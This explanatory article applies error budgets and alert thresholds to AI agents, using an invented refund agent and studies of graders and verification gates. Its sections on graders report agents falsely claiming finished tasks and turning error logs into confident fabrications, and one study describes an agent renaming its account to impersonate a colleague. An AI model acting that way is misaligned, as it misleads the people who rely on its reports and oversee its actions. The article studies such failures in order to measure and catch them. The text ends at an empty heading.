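# Service-level objectives and error budgets for setting how strict AI agent alerts and checks should be

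## What are service-level objectives and error budgets, and why alert on them?

A service-level objective is a target for how often a service must work over a stated period. An error budget is the number of failures that the target permits. Both are part of site reliability engineering (SRE), a way of running large online services that Google began developing in 2003 and many other organisations have since adopted. Engineers use them to decide which faults should wake someone at night and which can wait until morning. Anyone who runs an AI agent faces the same decision, but it is harder because an agent's failures are often wrong answers or wrong actions that produce no error code.

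### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

A service-level indicator (SLI) measures one aspect of how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability engineering, recommends calculating nearly all indicators as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. For a website, this might be the fraction of requests that succeed, or the fraction answered within 100 milliseconds. The indicator ranges from 0%, when nothing works, to 100%, when nothing is broken.

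The service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The error budget is one minus the target, multiplied by the number of events.

People often confuse an objective with a service-level agreement (SLA), which is a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to a missed target. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, if missing a target has no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an objective. A company can have both, with an internal objective stricter than the target in the contract, so that its engineers notice trouble before customers can claim a penalty.

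Consider a web service with an objective of 99.9% over 30 days. Its error budget is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, so a total outage of about 43 minutes uses it up. Counting requests instead of minutes is more flexible. If the service receives 3 million requests in the period, it may fail 3,000 of them, and an incident that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget. (A service's burn rate is how fast it uses up its budget, relative to the speed the objective allows.) Google mostly counts requests because, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, a globally distributed service is nearly always up somewhere. Counting events suits agents too, because an agent is seldom "down" in any useful sense, but each task it completes is either right or wrong.

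### Where the practice came from

Companies used to divide the people who wrote software from the people who kept it running. Developers wanted to launch new features, while operators, who were on call for outages, wanted the system left alone. Google estimates that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's first SRE book, describes how the two sides fought. Operators added launch reviews that checked for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which escaped review. The founder of Google's SRE team, a software engineer who took over a production group in 2003, set out to remove the conflict by giving both sides one number to manage.

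That number was the error budget. *(Un)Reliability Budgets* (Roth, 2015), an early published account, called it the "unreliability budget". In Roth's account, product managers set a target for the quarter, the monitoring system measures what the service achieved, and the difference is the budget remaining. With a target of 99.999%, for example, a problem that fails 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries uses up 20% of the budget. Developers may release new versions while some budget remains, but only critical bug fixes once it is gone. Today a written error budget policy usually sets out such consequences in advance.

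Service-level objectives and error budgets make sense only if some failures are acceptable, and Google argues that they are. It says 100% is the wrong reliability target for basically everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as notable exceptions. Users reach a service through a laptop, a home network and an internet provider, which together fail far more than 0.001% of the time, so users cannot notice the difference between 99.999% and 100% reliability. Google also estimates that an increment of reliability may cost a hundred times more than the previous one. A service that must never fail also can never change, because changes break things, and a team held to a perfect record can do little except react to the latest breach.

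These arguments don't all apply equally well to AI agents. The argument about home networks concerns availability. A weak connection can hide a failed page load, because the user just tries again, but it doesn't hide a payment of the wrong amount. The arguments from cost and change apply better, because people who run agents want to replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions, and every such change can introduce errors. Some agent actions may also need reliability closer to that of anti-lock brakes than that of a web page.

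O'Reilly published the second edition of Google's first SRE book, *Site Reliability Engineering*, in late 2026 (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Beyer and colleagues call it completely rewritten and have added material on the value of reliability, cloud services and the impact of AI. The third chapter, which made the case for error budgets in the first edition, is now about safety engineering, particularly major outages in which no single component fails. It opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

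The new chapter seems to add to the older practice rather than retreat from it. Google now uses AI agents in its own operations, and its *AI in SRE* lists error budget status among the things a risk assessment considers before such an agent may act. The shift of attention still matters for anyone borrowing the method for agents, because every part of an agent system can work as intended while the result is wrong.

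### Alerting on symptoms

An alert is a notification meant for a person. A page interrupts that person at once, while a ticket waits for working hours. Google tries to limit pages because people who receive too many begin to skim or ignore them, including those about real problems.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes symptoms, which are what is broken, from causes, which are why it is broken. An alert that pages someone can be set on either. For example, when a website returns HTTP 500 codes, which report a server failure, users see error pages. An alert on the rate of those codes is an alert on a symptom. The errors may come from a database that refuses connections, and an alert on the refused connections is an alert on a cause. The cause alert can fire when no users are affected, for instance because a second database has taken over. It also does not fire when the same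 error pages have a different cause that no one thought to monitor.

Anomaly alerts are looser still, because they fire when a measurement departs from its usual pattern, such as a sudden rise in memory use on one server, whether or not anyone has linked that measurement to harm. Google advises never alerting a person merely because "something seems a bit weird", except when auditing the security of very narrowly scoped components. It also keeps a few simple rules that detect unexpected changes in the rate of user requests.

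The preference for alerting on symptoms goes back to *My Philosophy on Alerting*, an essay by the Google engineer Ewaschuk, who wanted every page to be urgent, important, actionable and real. It has spread well beyond Google. The *Alerting* guidance for Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, recommends the essay and advises users to keep alerts few and tie them to symptoms that cause pain to end users.

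Davidovič and Beyer (2019), both of Google, call the details of good alerting "varied and contentious" in *Reduce toil through better alerting* and argue that sorting alerts into symptoms and causes creates needless work. Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause does depend on the team. Slow database reads are a symptom to the team that runs the database and a cause to the team that runs the website. An objective doesn't end this dispute, but it narrows it, because once a team has decided which events count as failures for its users, anything that uses up the error budget is a symptom.

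### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an alert works, and both depend on which events count as significant. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines a significant event as one that consumes a large fraction of the error budget. An alert's precision is the proportion of its firings that correspond to a significant event, and its recall is the proportion of significant events that make it fire. In an invented example, a month has 8 significant events and 40 alerts, of which 6 each match a different event. Precision is 6 out of 40, or 15%, because the other 34 alerts interrupted the people on call for nothing significant. Recall is 6 out of 8, or 75%, because two significant events triggered no alert.

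Making an alert stricter usually raises recall and lowers precision. Google illustrates this with the most obvious rule for a 99.9% objective, which is to alert whenever the error rate over the past ten minutes reaches 0.1%. The rule misses almost nothing, but ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget. The alert could fire up to 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its objective and nobody needed to act. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* points out that no team can have perfect precision and recall along with instant detection and an alert that stops as soon as the problem does. Teams have to compromise on at least one of these, and the error budget gives them a basis for choosing which.

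An error budget is only as useful as the objective behind it, as Google learned from Bigtable, its large storage system. Bigtable's objective was based on the average performance of an artificial, well-behaved client, and the slowest 5% of requests dragged that average down. The system emailed engineers as the service approached the limit and paged them when it crossed it. There were so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the problems that did affect users. The team turned off the email alerts and temporarily loosened the objective, basing it on the response time that 75% of requests stay within. With fewer interruptions, engineers could fix the underlying faults. This is Google's own account and includes no before-and-after counts, so it is weak evidence for any particular rule. But it does show that alerts can match an objective accurately and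 still be useless if the objective doesn't reflect what users experience.

### Agents, and answers that are wrong without an error

Here, an agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, which are other programs that look up information or take actions. A task is one complete job, from the request to the final result. A runtime check tests an agent's output or action while the agent works, and can log what it finds, block the action, or escalate it to a person. One example is Google's risk assessment of each action its operations agents propose, which takes into account current deployments, active incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget.

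An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent looks up the order, retrieves the refund policy, works out an amount, calls the payment system and writes a reply. Every call can return a success code. But if the agent read last year's policy, or refunded the whole order when only one item was broken, the payment system will still issue the wrong refund. The customer may not complain, particularly if the mistake is in their favour.

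Site reliability engineers knew about this kind of failure long before agents existed. Google counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it. The problem was somewhat marginal in ordinary web services, though. Google says correctness should matter in all systems, but that it usually isn't the reliability team's responsibility because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure.

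Contracts for AI services make the same distinction. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)* counts a valid request as an error only if it returns a code in the 500 range, and it counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail this way for at least five consecutive minutes. A model that answered every request promptly but wrongly for a month would therefore have no downtime. This is reasonable, because the supplier of a model cannot know what the right refund was. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to define and measure correctness.

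The refund agent and its figures are invented for illustration. It handles 1,000 tasks a day, or 30,000 in a 30-day window. Before any checks, 5% of its results are wrong, or 1,500 in the window. The shop sets an objective of 97% correct after checks, so the error budget is 3% of 30,000, or 900 escaped errors. An escaped error is a wrong result that passes the runtime checks and reaches the customer or the payment system. To stay within the budget, the checks must stop at least 600 of the 1,500 wrong results. They will also stop some correct refunds, and these false blocks cause problems of their own.

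A 97% target has precedent, though it is looser than the web service's 99.9%. Google's workbook proposes a 97% objective in its worked example, the backend of a mobile game, based on a measured success rate of 97.123% over four weeks. That objective allows 109,897 failed requests.

The figure itself matters less than that someone chose it and wrote down why. Google asks that the document behind every objective name the people who approved it and explain where the numbers came from, even if somebody made them up, so that later engineers do not mistake a guess for a finding. Runtime checks and alerts also have numbers in them, usually a threshold that sets their strictness, or how readily they fire. The threshold for the refund agent's check might be the software's default, or an engineer might have tightened it after a bad week and never revisited it. If the check stops 50 refunds a day, the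 shop cannot judge from the count alone whether that is too many or too few. It would need to know who chose the threshold and what error rate they meant to tolerate.

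## What should count as a failure when an agent does the work?

An objective of 97% correct is incomplete until the shop decides what to count. It could measure the refund agent's work at several levels. A model call is one request to the language model, and a tool call is one request to another program, such as the order database. A step is one round in which the model chooses an action and reads the result. A task is the whole job. A user journey is everything the customer goes through to get the problem solved. It can include several tasks, as when the first refund was too small and the customer writes again.

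The lower levels are easier to count because software already logs every call and its return code, but customers don't see those calls. Suppose the agent mistypes an order number, gets a "not found" error, then searches by email address and issues the correct refund. An indicator based on tool calls would record a failure, even though the customer got the refund they were owed.

### Errors that the agent repairs

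*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes three terms from dependable computing that help with such cases. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the service was supposed to do. The mistyped number caused an error, because the agent briefly concluded that the order did not exist. The agent then corrected itself, so there was no failure to count against an error budget for tasks.

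Agents often repair their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browsed websites and edited documents, and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these without help, typically within two or three steps. If every error had counted against the error budget, about half of those counted would have been errors the agents fixed themselves.

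The same data show why nobody should infer a task's result from its steps. Among runs with at least one known error, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every known error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) labels errors step by step but scores recovery on the task's final outcome, because a return to correct steps does not by itself rescue a run.

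Some errors count as failures even if the agent repairs them. Wang and colleagues point out that a malformed call may be a recovered error, but an unauthorised disclosure is a failure whatever the final answer is. They describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back. For the refund agent, a wrong lookup that it corrects is not a failure, but a second payment to the same customer is, even if the agent notices and asks for the money back.

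Step records are still useful for diagnosis, because an engineer who looks only at the last step will often miss the original error. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically occurred about 18% of the way through, long before its symptom appeared. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

The user journey is closest to what the customer cares about, but it is slow and hard to measure. The shop would have to link separate conversations and wait to see whether the customer came back, which a customer who received too much money may never do. The task is a reasonable compromise because it has a clear end and the shop can compare its result with what should have happened.

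Each attempt should count as a separate event if it can affect the outside world. If an agent issues a wrong payment, for example, a successful retry does not undo it. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involved calls to business software. The gap between the best and worst models was only seven percentage points in the share of tasks passed at least once, but 44 points in the share passed all five times. Counting only the best attempt would hide most of that difference.

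### What a task target requires of each step

People who build agents often ask how reliable each step must be. The simplest calculation assumes that a task has 20 steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. If *p* is the chance that one step succeeds, the chance that the task succeeds is *p* multiplied by itself 20 times:

*p*^20 = 0.97, so *p* = 0.97^(1/20) ≈ 0.9985

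Each step must therefore succeed about 99.85% of the time. At 97% per step, about 54% of tasks would succeed. In the illustrative refund agent example, 30,000 tasks of 20 steps each would make 600,000 steps in the window, of which about 913 could fail. That is slightly more than the 900 failed tasks the budget allows, because a few tasks would contain two failed steps.

An agent can make more errors and still meet the target if it corrects some of them before they do harm. If it corrected half, it could make an error on about 0.3% of steps rather than 0.15%.

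The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Wan and colleagues tested it by giving models short subtasks separately and then in chains of up to 20. One model, GPT-5.5, passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks. If its successes were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that at least one model could pass, the pass rate was 74.4%, compared with the 41.4% expected under independence.

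Part of this gap arises because the grading could pass a chain without checking every intermediate result. Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects correlation, because a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the later part too. A team that multiplied its step rates would have expected far more failures than occurred. The calculation shows that 97% per step is far too low for a long task that needs every step to succeed, but it is a poor estimate of how many tasks fail. The shop would do better to grade finished tasks directly.

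### Where the verdict comes from

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a finished task was good. It can rely on the agent's own report, error codes and health signals, a transcript of the run, or the state of the outside system. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists.

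The agent's own report is the easiest evidence to collect and often the least reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows it hasn't. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, 45–48% of failures were false successes. The share was only 3% in a telecoms setting, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This is consistent with false claims being less common when a second party can check, but the evidence comes from a single setting with 15 cases.

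Advani had five models read agent transcripts and judge, using several different prompts, whether each reported success was real. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of completion. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, a simple classifier trained on word frequencies caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

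### An experiment with five completion policies

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, compared all these kinds of evidence on the same runs. They used a live data service that shares files across independently run storage sites, where changes take time to spread even when everything works. Seven models attempted each of two tasks eight times, for a total of 56 attempts per task, with a 30-second deadline. The placement task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it arrived. The deletion task was to remove a file from every site.

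Before each run, an operator fixed a condition that a program could check, such as the file at the target site having the expected number of bytes. A separate program, which the agent could not influence, checked that condition every three seconds until the deadline. Its result served as the reference. The researchers then worked out what result each of four other policies would have given with less evidence: believing the agent, accepting the run unless a call or health alarm fired, having Claude Sonnet 5 read the transcript, and checking the service once, when the agent reported. They also repeated the placement task with a 35-second delay added to the transfer, so that no run could meet the deadline even though every call succeeded.

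Without the added delay, 33 of the 56 placements met the condition in time and 23 did not. The table's fourth column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the success rate a dashboard would have shown under each policy.

| Source of the verdict | Bad placements accepted (of 23) | Good placements not accepted (of 33) | Success rate shown | Bad placements accepted, delay added (of 56) | Bad deletions accepted (of 16) |
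|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 80% | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and health signals | 14 | 1 | 82% | 47 | 11 |
| Model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 23% | 1 | 0 |
| Service state, read once at report time | 1 | 0 | 61% | 0 | 9 |
| Service state, watched until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 59% | 0 | 0 |

The same 56 runs could therefore appear to show a service that works 82% or 23% of the time. An error budget based on either figure would be meaningless. The bottom row has no errors because it is the reference, so its zeros don't show that the method is perfect.

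In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had read something back before it claimed success, so carelessness explains only some of the false reports. Several agents treated acceptance of the transfer request as proof that the file had arrived, and others read the size of the whole folder instead of the file. In a separate comparison, telling agents the exact target, condition and deadline reduced missed placements from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still falsely reported six of those eight as complete.

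The transcript judge erred in the opposite direction from Advani's judges. It accepted no bad placements, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 good ones. On deletion it accepted nothing, good or bad, and 44 of its 56 answers counted as undetermined. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A team can't tell whether a model grader is too lenient or too strict, or correct the measured rate for its mistakes, until it has compared the grader's answers with known results.

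For placements, checking the service once was nearly as good as checking it continuously, but for deletions it accepted 9 of the 16 bad ones. The number of failures also depends on the deadline. When Orzechowski and colleagues scored the same 56 placements against other deadlines, all of them missed a 10-second deadline and 20 missed a 40-second one. Someone therefore has to choose whether success means that the file arrived or that it arrived within 30 seconds.

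### Using the verdict as a gate

In new runs, the researchers used the reference verdict as a runtime check, so an agent could not report completion until the separate program had confirmed the required state. If the check failed, the system either waited and checked again or sent the agent back to try again, for up to three rounds.

All 56 placements without the added delay ended in verified completion. With the delay, 53 of 56 did, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that the task was unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109 accepted completions, so the true contradiction rate is below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. The researchers tested deletion only without the delay. They could include 50 of the 56 planned gated deletions, and all 50 ended in verified completion.

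The gate raised model spending by 5–17% on the two models for which the researchers had direct billing. For Claude Sonnet 5, eight placements without the delay cost $1.84 with the gate and $1.57 without it. The checking program used very little computing power. These figures exclude the cost of the storage service and of the engineering work to write the conditions.

The study covers one service, two tasks and one artificial fault. Placement compared only the number of bytes, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. The trials ran on a shared live system, where background traffic may have affected the rates. The conditions were also unusually easy to write because the expected file size was known before the agent started.

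Refunds are harder to check because the payment system's records can show whether an agent made the refund it claimed, but not whether the amount was correct. To catch wrong amounts, the shop needs a rule or a person to work out the correct refund independently, probably for only a sample of tasks.

A task can also fail even when the outside system ends up in the right state. Wan and colleagues required both the correct state and a correct final answer. On the longest chains, excluding two groups with tasks that no model had passed, 77% of failed runs reached the right state but gave an answer that the grader rejected. Nearly all of these came from two of the simulated environments, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. An agent can also break procedure on the way to a correct result. Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27–78% of the successes reported on one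 benchmark included a procedural violation, such as skipping a required policy check. If the refund agent pays the right amount without verifying the customer's identity, the shop has to decide in advance whether that counts as good.

The definition of failure also has to cover tasks that the agent hands to a person. A handover is not an escaped error, since no wrong result reached the customer. But if handovers counted as successes, an agent that handed over everything would have a perfect record. One solution is to leave handovers out of the correctness indicator and use a separate indicator for the share of tasks that the agent finishes by itself.

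### Separate indicators for separate behaviours

Similarly, an agent can complete a task correctly but late. In the gated placement runs without the delay, every task eventually succeeded, but 29 of the 56 failed their first verification and needed another round. Orzechowski and colleagues kept those missed deadlines on the record, and they suggest that verdicts on individual tasks could feed an error budget. Using separate indicators for correctness and speed allows such a task to be recorded as correct but late, rather than just good or bad.

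Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, argues in *What if your agent's hallucinations had a budget?* (September 2026) that an agent's quality consists of several behaviours that fail independently. An agent can be helpful but occasionally toxic, or give the right answer but cost three times what it should. Grafana Labs advises teams to choose the few behaviours that matter for their agent, measure each one separately and, if useful, give each its own error budget. Its examples include groundedness (whether the answer rests on the information the agent was given), fulfilment of the request, toxicity, latency and cost.

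A blended score would hide these differences. If the refund agent became faster and less accurate in the same week, the average might not change. With separate indicators, the shop also knows whom to call, because a slow database and an outdated refund policy need different people to fix them.

Groundedness and correctness are worth measuring separately because an agent can base its answer on an outdated source. If a refund agent applies last year's policy, its answer is grounded but the refund is wrong, and a groundedness indicator would not show the error.

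The drawback of separate targets is that failures add up across indicators. If five indicators each pass 97% of the time and fail independently, only about 86% of tasks have no fault. A team that wants most tasks to be good in every respect has to set tighter individual targets or use fewer indicators.

Some of these measurements are simple. A text pattern can detect a leaked password, and a clock can measure latency. Others need a model to give a rating, which then has to be converted because an error budget counts each event as either good or bad. Grafana Labs uses a scale of one to five and counts a rating of four or more as a pass. The indicator is then the share of conversations that pass.

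The choice of pass mark can decide whether a target is met. Suppose 1,000 of the refund agent's replies receive 600 fives, 310 fours, 60 threes, 20 twos and 10 ones (an invented distribution). With a pass mark of four, 91% are good, but lowering it to three raises that to 97%, and the shop meets the same target without any change in the agent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) scores the finished work from 0 to 1 and counts only a full 1 as a pass, which is the strictest approach. That suits tasks where a partly correct result is useless, but it would be too harsh for judging the tone of an email.

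Grafana Labs describes a practice but gives no data on whether teams that follow it have fewer failures. Its argument for separate indicators doesn't depend on such data, because the behaviours can fail separately. Microsoft and other suppliers also offer built-in indicators for agents, but someone still has to decide whether an indicator's definition of "good" fits the task.

### A vocabulary for agent quality

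Jouneaux and Cabot (2025), in *AgentSLA*, try to make the list of behaviours systematic by extending ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that divides software quality into nine main characteristics. They add several qualities for agents, few of which would have appeared in an objective for a website: sustainability (the environmental impact of training and running a model), output properties such as conciseness and consistency, autonomy (how often the agent has to ask the user for more information), understandability (how well people can follow its decisions), and fairness, which they treat as part of reliability.

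They also propose a formal language for writing service-level agreements that a computer can process. An agreement specifies the agent it covers, any conditions that must hold for the agreement to apply, and the objectives. In their example, an agent must begin to answer in less than one second on average over its last ten messages. The refund agent's agreement might apply only to orders placed in the past year, which would keep older orders out of the count.

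Each measurement includes an uncertainty value because the same model can respond differently to the same request. A drift metric tracks changes over time by subtracting the average for one period from the average for the next. If the refund agent were 99% correct one week and 97.5% correct the next, it would meet its objective both times, but the drift metric would show a fall of 1.5 percentage points.

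Jouneaux and Cabot acknowledge that they have only partly validated the scheme and that users can't yet add their own measurements. Some of the qualities they list, including creativity, have no precise metric. They define accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions, so the shop still has to decide what makes a refund correct.

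## How large an error rate should be tolerated, and who should decide?

Once the shop has defined a correct refund, it still has to choose how many incorrect ones to accept. The only justification so far for the refund agent's 97% target is that it resembles the target for Google's mobile game. A team could base the number on how the agent performs now, what users notice, how often people make mistakes in the same job, or how much harm errors cause. These methods often give different targets, and only the last one weighs the harm from errors against the expense of preventing them.

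### Present performance

Google's two books on site reliability engineering seem to disagree about whether a team should base its target on current performance. In the first, Google advises against it because the team can end up committed to a target that takes heroic efforts to meet. In the later workbook, Google accepts current performance as a starting point if the team has no other information and has a good process for revising the target. The workbook's mobile game example rounds the measured success rate down to get a 97% target, and rounds a response time of 432 milliseconds up to 450.

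Present performance shows what a team can achieve without extra work, but not whether users should have to accept that error rate. Without checks, the refund agent is right 95% of the time. A 95% target would permit 1,500 wrong refunds in the window, and the shop could meet it without adding any checks. Basing a target on present performance can also make it too strict. If the agent were 99.5% correct during a quiet month of simple cases, the shop might adopt that figure as its target and be unable to meet it once harder cases arrived.

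### What users notice

When deciding what error rate to tolerate, Google sometimes considers the errors users already experience. It measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, and reasons that if a service fails less often than this, users can't tell its failures from connection errors. This works as a limit for a website but not for the refund agent, because a poor connection doesn't hide a wrong refund amount.

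Some agent failures are also hard for users to recognise. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines eight weeks of incidents in a continuously running agent system and describes "fail-plausible" failures, in which the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In four incidents, models turned material such as error logs and old alerts into confident fabrications, including software releases that did not exist. A user who believes such a message has no reason to complain, so a target based on complaints would be too loose.

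Complaints are more useful for testing the definition of failure. Google compares the number of support tickets each day with the error budget lost that day. The two are correlated in its example, but one day had only 5 tickets and lost 10% of the budget, while another had 40 tickets and lost none. For the refund agent, a day like the first might mean that it had overpaid people, and a day like the second that customers objected to something the indicator did not count, such as rude replies.

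Users' expectations also depend on what they pay and what competitors offer. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower availability target for the site than for its business products, because rapid development mattered more. Competitors provide little guidance on agents. According to Nobl9, which sells software for managing service-level objectives, no AI lab publishes a numeric objective for its agents.

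### The error rate of people doing the same job

If staff handled refunds before the agent did, their error rate is a natural comparison, but it may be hard to establish. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had this difficulty with financial advisers. Its *Retirement income advice thematic review* (2024) examined advice files from 24 firms, which were not a representative sample. Of 67 files, 45 contained suitable advice, 7 raised concerns and 15 had gaps that prevented a full assessment. Another ten lacked key documents. The share of unsuitable advice among the 67 could therefore be from 10%, if all 15 incomplete files contained suitable advice, to 33%, if none did.

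A fair comparison would need the same grader and the same definition of a correct refund for staff and agent. Even then, equal error rates would not mean equal risk, because staff make many different mistakes, while an agent with an outdated policy can repeat one mistake in every case until someone notices. Matching the staff's error rate might also be too modest a goal if the shop could cheaply prevent half of the agent's errors.

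### The cost of the next error avoided

In Google's example of weighing cost against benefit, a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would save 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that.

The general rule is to stop tightening alerts and checks when preventing the next error would cost more than the error itself. A step that costs *c* and prevents *n* errors, with an average loss of *L* each, is worth taking when *c* is less than *n* × *L*.

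Suppose one wrong refund causes an average loss of $20, counting the misdirected money, the staff time to correct it and the harm to the customer. The shop can reduce errors with better tools, stricter checks and more human review, but each step costs more than the last. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Escaped errors in the window | Extra cost of the step | Cost per extra error avoided |
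|---|---|---|
| From 1,500 to 1,200 (5% to 4%) | $1,500 | $5 |
| From 1,200 to 900 (4% to 3%) | $4,500 | $15 |
| From 900 to 600 (3% to 2%) | $9,000 | $30 |
| From 600 to 300 (2% to 1%) | $27,000 | $90 |

The shop should stop at 900 errors, which gives the 97% target. Going on to 600 would cost another $9,000 and save only $6,000, since each error costs $20. The average cost would be misleading here, because reaching 600 errors would cost $15,000 in total and prevent 900 errors, or about $17 each, which is less than the cost of an error.

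This is the best of the four methods because it makes the assumptions behind the target explicit, although the result is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*. If an error cost $35 instead of $20, the shop should continue to 2%. The cost of each step should also include the cost of delaying or blocking correct refunds.

An average loss can hide a few very expensive errors. If 999 errors cost $10 each and one costs $10,010, the average is $20, but a measure that prevents only the cheap ones saves half of what the calculation predicts. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. A refund that is too small saves the shop money if the customer doesn't object, so a shop that counted only its own losses would have little reason to prevent such errors.

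### Bajaj's risk classes

A team that can't estimate its losses might prefer a ready-made limit. Priyanka Bajaj, an independent researcher, offers a set of such limits in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). Bajaj argues that a target shouldn't be based on a model's accuracy figures, because the same model can serve uses with very different tolerances for failure. The framework assigns each use to one of four risk classes.

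| Risk class | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, product recommendations |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes, research assistants |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. If *W* is the weighted total, *N* the number of requests and *B* the limit for the class, the share of the budget used is:

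utilisation = (*W* ÷ (*N* ÷ 1,000)) ÷ *B* × 100%

Below 50% the status is "healthy", from 50% to 80% "elevated", from 80% to 100% "warning", and above 100% "breached".

Bajaj illustrates the formula with a financial firm whose credit assistant receives 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests against a limit of 1, so the assistant has used 5% of its budget and is healthy. Bajaj's table, however, lists it at 50% with a status of "warning", though even 50% would only be "elevated" under the framework's own bands. The table's entry for the firm's customer chatbot does follow the formula, with 4 weighted failures in 500,000 requests using 0.16% of the budget.

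The mistake makes the framework look much stricter than it is. In the table, two serious failures in a month are enough for a warning. Under the formula, the credit assistant could have 16 critical failures in a month and still count as healthy, and it would not breach its budget until the 34th.

Bajaj describes the decision-critical limit as a failure rate of 0.1%, but because failures are weighted by severity, this holds only if every failure is of medium severity. The limit would be one failure in 3,000 requests if all failures were critical, and one in 500 if all were low severity.

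The limits are also hard to apply to agents, because a "request" could mean a whole task or a single model call. If each task counts as a request, the limit for customer-facing systems would allow the illustrative refund agent 150 weighted failures in 30,000 tasks. Its 900 permitted errors, if all were of medium severity, would use 600% of that budget. But if each task took 20 model calls and each call counted as a request, the same errors would use only 30%.

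### Whether regulation supports the limits

Bajaj writes that regulated practice supports the boundaries between classes, and cites three sets of rules for the decision-critical class. The first is the EU's AI Act, which sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The relevant text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare that level in the instructions for use, but sets no maximum error rate. These requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

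Organisations that help companies comply with the Act have not found a number in it either. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define its terms. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* treats documenting error rates as a yes-or-no requirement, but leaves the suitability of accuracy thresholds to be judged in context.

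Bajaj also calls a 0.1% rate of undetected failures consistent with the Basel rules, which are international standards for banks, but cites the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), instead. DORA doesn't supply a number for this purpose. It requires each financial firm to set its own tolerance for technology risk, in line with its appetite for risk (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

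The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets a numeric tolerance for the models that banks build to estimate their trading losses, but that tolerance doesn't support a 0.1% failure rate for AI decisions. Each day the model produces a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. A multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model.

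Bajaj cites the third source as FCA review TR24/1, with a title about artificial intelligence, but TR24/1 is the review on retirement advice described above.

The limits are therefore Bajaj's own proposal. Grouping uses by the harm an error could do is sensible, and the AI Act treats some uses more strictly than others. But a firm that adopts the 0.1% figure should record it as a judgement, not a regulatory requirement.

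### One weighted budget or several

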